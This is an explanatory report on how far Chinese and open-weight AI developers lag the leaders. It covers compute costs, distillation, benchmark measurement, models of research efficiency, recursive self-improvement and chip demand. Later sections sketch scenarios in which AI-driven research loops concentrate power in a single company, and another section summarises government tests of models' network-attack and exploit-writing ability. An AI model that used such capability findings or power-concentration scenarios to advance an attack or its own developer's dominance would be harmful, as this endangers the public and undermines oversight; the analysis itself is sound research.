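If methods became ten times as efficient each year, a developer stuck at a tenth of the leader's compute would need about a year to match the leader's current model. Real followers have been quicker, and most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the **capability lag** (the time between a leader reaching a level of ability and a follower matching it) between three and ten months. The followers are mostly Chinese companies that release open-weight models, so figures for "Chinese" and "open" models cover mostly the same developers.

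### What DeepSeek spent

According to Josephson, the final training run for DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the first American export controls. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, a figure often cited as R1's training cost. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the shock this figure caused at a time when American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train a model. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

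The $5.6 million covers one successful run. As Heim and Huang point out, it leaves out staff, preliminary experiments, data and infrastructure. It also leaves out the compute DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. On 2,000 chips, the run would have taken about 58 days. Heim and Huang cite reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 H800s, enough to do the same work in under two and a half days. If those reports are right, the run used only a small part of DeepSeek's compute stock.

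Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimate for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 matched, is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but this is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little training. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1.

Supporters of the diffusion view could point out that DeepSeek came within four months of the leader with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Heim and Huang replied that DeepSeek's costs fitted the long-running trend in efficiency. But if efficiency improves tenfold a year, four months of progress cuts the compute needed only by about half. DeepSeek's own methods, data from stronger models or an error in the o1 estimate would have to explain the remaining factor of about five.

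Later events fit the concentration view better, because DeepSeek never turned its achievement into a lead. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came sixth on LiveBench, a general test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) calls V4.1 Flash the highest-ranked Chinese model there since R1.

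Other Chinese developers have overtaken DeepSeek at times. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3 in July. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) describes "a rotating cast of dozens" of Chinese developers. The lag between countries is measured using each country's best model, so it can stay short even if no single Chinese company keeps up for long.

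### Inventing and copying methods

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers three ways a developer might make up for a tenfold gap: inventing methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

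A follower has some advantages in developing new methods. Its training runs are smaller, so a failed experiment wastes less compute and it can try riskier ideas. DeepSeek has produced several notable methods, including one that reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts.

But the leaders can pay more for talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI also developed the transformer-based language model and the first reasoning models. Ho suspects that the leaders invent faster, though a few famous inventions are weak evidence for that. He also concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute.

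Other developers can copy the leaders' advances. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It used roughly half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Ho has also heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

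A developer that copies a method still has to find out which details matter and then train a new model. If the training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Leaders also copy from followers. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't spare them most of the research. Ho doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

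### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because only followers have a better model to learn from. Strictly, it means training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token, but a follower that buys access to a leader's model usually sees only the finished text.

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

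| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability. The smallest still did well on MATH but scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer could therefore choose a test on which a distilled model looks almost as good as its teacher.

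The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, needs far less memory than R1 but nearly as many operations per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

These scores don't show how well the student models would have done without distillation from R1. When Epoch AI compared the students with ordinary models, distillation seemed to reduce the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several times over on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. The two estimates differ so much that neither is a good guide to general ability.

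Broader evidence suggests a smaller saving from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so distillation alone saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

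Ho tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably doesn't close it. Reasoning in particular usually requires large-scale training by trial and error, which a follower must still do itself. Distillation can save much more compute when the follower wants only a narrow ability, which makes it harder for a government to keep one dangerous skill out of others' hands.

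By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly made at least ten million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Ho quotes, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model. According to The Business Times, allegations of distillation have drawn closer scrutiny of Chinese models from American regulators and could lead to bans.

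Outsiders have tried to check such accusations by looking for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often. By this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Ho isn't sure how much weight this evidence deserves, since he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. A model could also pick up another model's wording from AI-written text on the web.

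### The measured lags

Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but a period of much shorter lags began with R1, whose lag was four months.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* also lists results on particular skills. The AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, covers hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

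| Follower | What the tests cover | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | General ability | 3 | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| Open models | General ability | 4 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models*, 2026 |
| Open models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models*, 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 | CAISI, May 2026 |
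| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 | CAISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI, July 2026 |
| Open models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Chinese models | Dozens of tests | 6.5 | 80,000 Hours, December 2026 |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But it warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

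Three months after that jump, Kimi K3 had not matched it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

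However, Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try again. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

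Followers' models also tend to be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, the longest attempt it allowed on the network attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

### Why the estimates differ

The lag between developers is hard to define because scores jump when new models are released. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier with 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the 7.8-point gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro amounts to more than six months of progress.

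The same ambiguity affects the averages. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open models corresponds to a gap of eight index points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The second figure is longer because a closed model usually overshoots the score that an open model later reaches, so a smooth trend would have passed that score earlier.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 therefore prefers to fit smooth lines to both groups of models and compare the lines. CAISI also fits trend lines, which may be one reason its estimates of the lag are longer than Epoch AI's.

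Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. DeepSeek's reported results made V4 Pro look about two months behind, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 74% against 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, but 44% against 60% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in other languages. CAISI is part of the American government and may not be neutral, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

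*How far behind are open models* finds a similar pattern across its two sets of benchmarks. Developers may leave test questions in the training data or train on similar tasks, but some of the difference could have innocent causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its own scores. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

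The gap may be even wider in ordinary work, because leading companies learn more from business customers and can focus less on test scores. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was less useful than o1 despite matching it on tests.

A gap in percentage points can mislead even more. Stanford University's AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed" in 2026, when Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%, according to Business Today (2026). In September, V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of about 3%. But if the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, V4.1 Flash gave 14% more wrong answers. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

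A single skill is also a poor guide to how closely developers follow the leaders. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had nearly erased the American lead, based on a ranking for front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites. Five days later, the British and American testers published their hacking results. Qian observes that people kept describing China as catching up while evaluations kept showing it behind, and thinks that many are still living in the "DeepSeek shock".

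Unreleased models also make the measured lag too short. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of four months corresponds to a real one of seven. Ho thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the four-month lag measured for R1 is likely too short. But some followers withhold models too. Alibaba releases many open models but keeps its best ones closed, so a lag measured on open models can exaggerate how far behind Chinese developers are.

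### Why a steady lag fits both views

A lag also doesn't show how much compute each side used. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored nearly as well as GPT-5, which was released five months earlier and was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2 with 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 45% more compute. Unless the estimates leave out a lot of later training, better methods and data must account for most of that gain.

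A simple calculation shows how compute and the lag are related. Suppose a leader always has R times the follower's compute, both use the same methods, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. Then

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(G)

If each year the leader's compute quadruples and methods become ten times as efficient, G is 40. A tenfold advantage in compute then produces a constant lag of about seven and a half months. This is shorter than the year that a follower with a fixed number of chips would need, because both sides keep adding compute. If distillation makes up for a factor of three in compute, the lag falls to about four months. Both lags lie within the measured range, but the growth rates are so uncertain that the match could be luck.

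The follower can reach every level the leader reaches within eight months, whatever the leader spends, which supports the diffusion view. Supporters of the concentration view can answer that the leader still has ten times as much compute on any given day and that the follower has never caught up. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States, while Chinese models have been four to 14 months behind.

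Under the formula, it is also hard to infer the gap in compute from measured lags. If the leader's advantage tripled from 10 times to 30 times, the lag would grow only from seven and a half months to eleven. Current estimates of the lag differ by more than that. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, RAND says ten times, and CSIS's chip counts imply about three.

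A shorter lag doesn't prove that the follower is gaining either. If G rose from 40 to 100 while the leader kept its tenfold advantage, the lag would fall to six months because both sides were improving faster. This could at least partly explain the narrowing that AISI measured in hacking, since it came during a period of rapid progress at the frontier.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, while AISI finds that it has shrunk for hacking. Ho thinks the overall gap in compute has probably changed little so far, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

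He thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years. American data centers and export controls could widen the gap in compute, though Chinese developers might smuggle or rent more chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. If the lag stays near six months while the leaders' advantage in compute grows, either progress has sped up or followers are getting more from the leaders' methods and models than before.

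## Whether finding better methods takes a large compute stock

A developer that gets all its methods from the leaders will stay behind them. To overtake them it would have to find better methods itself, and researchers disagree about how much compute that takes. If good methods start as ideas that take little compute to develop, a small group of talented people can find them. If they come from large experiments, the developers with the most chips will also tend to have the most efficient methods, so a large compute stock would help them both find methods and use them. The question matters less for methods that developers publish, because everyone can use those.

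### What developers spend and what known methods cost

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute, excluding final training runs. Z.ai spent about $190 million on this over a year and MiniMax about $110 million, according to Denain and Wu. Some of this money paid for generating training data and for models the companies never released, rather than for testing methods.

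Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should devote a larger share of its spending to final runs. Only MiniMax's share is clearly larger than OpenAI's. But about 40% of MiniMax's training compute went to one video model, Hailuo 02, and without that model its share could be as low as 12%. Three companies are too few to show whether followers need less exploration.

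Barnett estimated how much compute it had taken to develop known methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, he listed 36 pre-training improvements that Meta or DeepSeek had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. He then added up the operations in the experiments that the original papers described.

Many of these experiments used very little compute. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight chips, and training all the models for their paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. An H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second could repeat that work in about 28 hours, which would cost about $56 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations to develop, because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, which can be checked without training a whole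 model. Some of those still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of splitting a training run across chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett used these figures to test the effect of limits on compute. If nobody could have used more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, about half of the improvements would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100s gives the same result.

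But excluding the nine negligible cases, the cost of a typical improvement nearly doubled each year. The operations behind each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of operations a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, or $1.4 million at the same rental price. A university group would struggle to pay that, but a company like DeepSeek could pay it many times a year.

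These sums are much smaller than the billions OpenAI spends. Failed experiments may account for much of the difference, because the original papers often leave them out. If one idea in fifty succeeds, each success in 2028 would cost about $70 million, half of what MiniMax spent on research and development compute in a year. Developers must also check that a promising method still works at full scale, and only some of the papers report doing so. Barnett's list also excludes closed developers' secret methods and everything after pre-training. However, leading developers may use so much compute partly because they have it. Barnett thinks researchers with less would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

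His count also gives every improvement equal weight. Amodei, whom Josephson quotes, says that leading companies often find methods equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. The transformer was probably the most valuable method on Barnett's list and also one of those that took less compute to find, so a very valuable method doesn't have to take a lot of compute. But it dates from 2017, when researchers could test a new design at close to full scale on a few chips.

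### Whether researchers can replace compute

A developer with few chips might try to compensate by hiring more or better researchers. Whether that works depends on how easily labour can replace compute in producing new methods, which economists measure with the **elasticity of substitution**, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, developers use about σ% more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

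Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute, K, and labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, so research effort is also 1. Labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

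| σ | Research effort after the increase | Limit if labour keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |

With equal weights, the same numbers apply if compute grows a hundredfold and labour stays the same. So if compute and labour are complements, the largest compute holder doesn't automatically have an advantage. A developer with plenty of chips and too few researchers would gain little from more chips. But if AI systems made research labour plentiful, chips would become the scarce input, and the largest holder would have the most of them.

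Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The simple version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, which means compute per employee rises about sixfold when compute's relative price halves, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

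The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the developer's largest models, since small tests may not show what works at full scale. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. Models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would achieve nothing.

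The data are too weak to show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures put OpenAI's research compute at about nine times its training compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" if it had changed. In the near-frontier version, their assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which pushes σ towards zero.

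The simple version is also fragile. Its σ falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute is priced differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

Under the near-frontier version, if a leader has ten times its follower's compute but trains models ten times as large, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than the follower. Its advantage is that it can test what works at sizes the follower can't. If researchers could reliably predict those results from experiments a thousandth of the size, the follower would be at much less of a disadvantage.

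### What ten times the compute would buy

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labour out and treats experiment compute, E, as the only input to algorithmic efficiency, A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures the return to extra compute, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 1/2, research speed grows with the square root of compute. From the same starting point, a developer with ten times the compute then progresses about 3.2 times as fast, and one with a hundred times the compute progresses ten times as fast.

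The leader's head start doesn't grow without limit, because the leader reaches the harder ideas sooner. Suppose β is also 1/2, the leader always has ten times the follower's compute, and both stocks triple every year. The two start with the same methods and share nothing afterwards, and the follower's methods become three times as efficient each year.

| Years | Leader's efficiency divided by follower's | Leader's effective compute divided by follower's |
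|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 37 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 60 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 91 |
| Long run | 10 | 100 |

The original tenfold advantage in chips becomes a hundredfold advantage in effective compute. (The exponents are made up, and a higher β would make the leader's gain smaller.)

This depends on the leader keeping all its methods secret. If the follower learned each method six months after the leader found it, the leader's long-run efficiency advantage would be at most the gain from six months of its discoveries, a factor of about 1.7. How quickly methods spread therefore matters at least as much as the compute needed to find them. The estimates by Mertens and colleagues also don't show the pattern in the table, since the developers with the most compute weren't clearly the most efficient.

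### Turning chips into researchers

Two developers with very different compute stocks could employ equally good people. AI systems that do research would change this, because the number a developer can run depends on its chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, total research labour is

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is human labour, K_inf is the inference compute set aside for research, A is algorithmic efficiency and c is the effective compute that one AI researcher needs.

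Suppose a leader and a follower each employ 1,000 human researchers and also run AI researchers, each of which needs ten chips. With 500,000 chips, the leader has 51,000 researchers in total, while the follower, with 50,000 chips, has 6,000. If better methods cut the requirement to one chip, the totals rise to 501,000 and 51,000. The two workforces were the same size before AI could do research, but the ratio between them approaches the tenfold ratio between their chips as AI makes up more of each workforce. The follower's talented staff would then make up for less of its shortage of chips.

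The formula treats an AI researcher as equal to a human one at everything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption by dividing research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. In its model, a developer assigns a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips to these tasks to get the most research done. The model leaves out experiments, although they compete with AI researchers for the same chips.

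Figures Anthropic published in September 2026 suggest that chips are already being turned into research labour. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. Claude either led the work or did large parts of it under close direction in more than 90% of cases. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, though Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

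These figures show who does the work but don't measure how much faster it goes. Anthropic, which sells the product in question, drew them from its own records, including Slack messages. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on such patchy, voluntary releases.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models it released in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce only about 20% of the published results in one test, and that they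 had saturated the test fifteen months later.

When one part of research speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall pace. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If review took a fifth of the original time and everything else became instant, the process would be only five times as fast.

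Experiments may limit progress more than review does. Researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, from the research organisation Forethought, expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck even if research labour became abundant. But they thought AI could make better use of that compute by designing experiments better, running smaller tests and working more on methods that need no large experiments. They estimated that progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also from Forethought, takes the optimistic side, arguing that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists have found inputs can replace each other in other fields.

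### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better methods make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would make progress accelerate even if developers added no chips or people. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of methods on capability > 1

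They set the return to research at 1, because methods have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and put the effect of methods on it at about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

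To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. The effect had been close to zero early in 2025, and Claude's score on the index has since risen by 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, so an improvement in methods leads to another a little over half as large, which leads to one about a third as large as the first. The improvements keep shrinking toward zero unless developers add chips or people.

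Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2–4% per point over the same rise. Researchers' productivity is also only part of research effort, because experiments need compute.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The best guess of Epoch AI's Anson Ho is that methods become ten times as efficient each year. If so, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which is less than Anthropic's reported gain. However, the hundredfold rise at OpenAI suggests that research inputs have been growing faster too, which would lower the return again. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to become more valuable as models improve, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

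An acceleration could also start and then stop. AI systems are likely to help most with work they can check using little compute, such as making software run faster on a chip. If that software already achieves 50% of the chip's peak speed, perfecting it can at most double the speed. Further progress would then depend on ideas that can only be tested by training a large model.

Methods that work best at large scale would impose another limit. An extreme model in the appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper has

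C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability and T is training compute. Better methods help only until A reaches T, and after that a developer needs more chips to gain anything at all. AI researchers working for someone with a small stock would reach this limit sooner.

In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8%. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50%, assuming that AI has already taken over all the research and that regulation doesn't interfere.

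### What a loop in software would mean for small stocks

Leading developers can already run more of the best AI systems on their own research than their rivals can. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* judged in April 2026 that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that they could later widen these developers' lead in ability even if their lead in compute stayed fixed.

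A self-sustaining loop would make the existing distribution of chips much more important. Training a new model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate, while building a chip factory takes years, so a developer that started with few chips could not build enough in time to catch up. Forethought expects whoever starts with the largest stock of chips and the best methods to reach more advanced abilities first, and thinks power could end up with a single company. If progress also required better chips or more factories, power would be spread more widely, because countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands have essential parts of the chip industry.

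Suppose research speed still grows with the square root of compute when AI does the research, and a leader's methods become 1,000 times as efficient in six months. A follower that starts with the same methods but has a tenth of the chips and learns nothing from the leader would take 3.2 times as long, or 19 months, to make the same gain. If progress is steady or accelerating, the follower's methods would be at most nine times as efficient after six months as they were at the start. The leader's methods would then be at least 110 times as efficient as the follower's, and the leader would also have ten times as many chips.

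A leak would narrow this gap abruptly. If AI does most of the research, fewer people may know the methods, so a rival would learn less by hiring staff. But a thief who copied the leader's model would get an AI researcher, and could run as many copies as the thief's chips allowed. Followers can also use open-weight models for research, though these are months behind the leading models, and that lag would matter far more if progress were accelerating.

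Forethought guesses that software might become about 10^12 times as efficient before reaching physical limits, but in one of its scenarios the acceleration fades after a gain of about 1,000 times. In the example, the follower would reach that level 13 months after the leader. It could then do whatever the leader could do when it reached that level, unless the leader had used those 13 months to stop it.

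## What a held stock of chips is worth as software improves

A developer that already has chips when a better method appears can use the method at once, but it has to pay for the chips while it waits. The method could also make the chips less valuable. If a job that needed ten chips now needs one, the owner has to find other work for the remaining nine. Whether there is enough work depends on how much demand for AI grows as it gets cheaper.

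### The rebound effect

People tend to use more of a resource when each task requires less of it, which economists call the **rebound effect**. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would keep finding new uses for cheaper power. A rebound strong enough to raise total consumption is known as the Jevons paradox.

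The outcome turns on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a new method lets each chip do g times as much work, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to 1/g of what it was, and customers buy g^ε times as much AI. Since each unit of AI needs only 1/g as much chip time, the number of chips they need changes by a factor of

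g^ε / g = g^(ε−1)

This factor is greater than 1 only if ε is greater than 1, meaning that demand responds more than proportionally. If chip rents stay the same, total spending on compute changes by the same factor.

Chipmakers can't change the world's stock overnight, however, so at first the rent changes instead. With a fixed number of chips, the rent each one earns changes by a factor of g^(1−1/ε). For a tenfold efficiency gain, the two formulas give:

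| Elasticity | Chips needed, if rents stay the same | Rent per chip, if the number of chips stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 times as many | 0.10 times as much |
| 1.1 | 1.26 times as many | 1.23 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as many | 2.2 times as much |

Suppose better software lets each chip do ten times the work. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy about 32 times as much AI and need more chips than before. If it is 0.5, they buy only 3.2 times as much and need about a third of the chips. In that case, someone holding a stock of chips would lose 90% of the rental income.

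### Epoch AI's case that spending will rise

A few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would probably raise spending on AI compute. It did not rely on the Jevons paradox, because efficiency gains in other markets have not always raised total consumption. More efficient use of water often has, but better fuel economy in vehicles has mostly saved fuel.

As computing has become cheaper, American spending on it has both risen and fallen as a share of GDP. It rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell to about 0.6% by early 2025, even though computing kept getting cheaper. One possible reason for the fall is that buyers had enough. A second smartphone adds little for someone who can use only one at a time.

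Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect AI to behave like computers before 2000. The first is the performance effect, in which better methods make very large training runs more attractive. The second is that cheaper AI can replace other things companies pay for, above all human labour. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, so if AI could do every job, spending on compute could grow a hundredfold relative to the economy.

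The exception is if deep learning stalls at about the level of existing chatbots. Nearly everyone would soon have a good enough chatbot, and a method that halved the compute needed to run it would mostly reduce the number of chips in use.

Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce spending, but they didn't necessarily cause this increase, because investors also expected much better models.

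### How buyers responded

In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap model led investors to bet that efficiency gains would reduce demand for chips. They sold Nvidia, and its shares fell 17% in one day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded, "Jevons paradox strikes again!", according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026).

For more than a year, events supported Nadella's view. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from 2025. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that the company would lack the capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably in 2027. But capital spending also pays for buildings and reflects what companies hope to sell later, so it measures current demand only indirectly.

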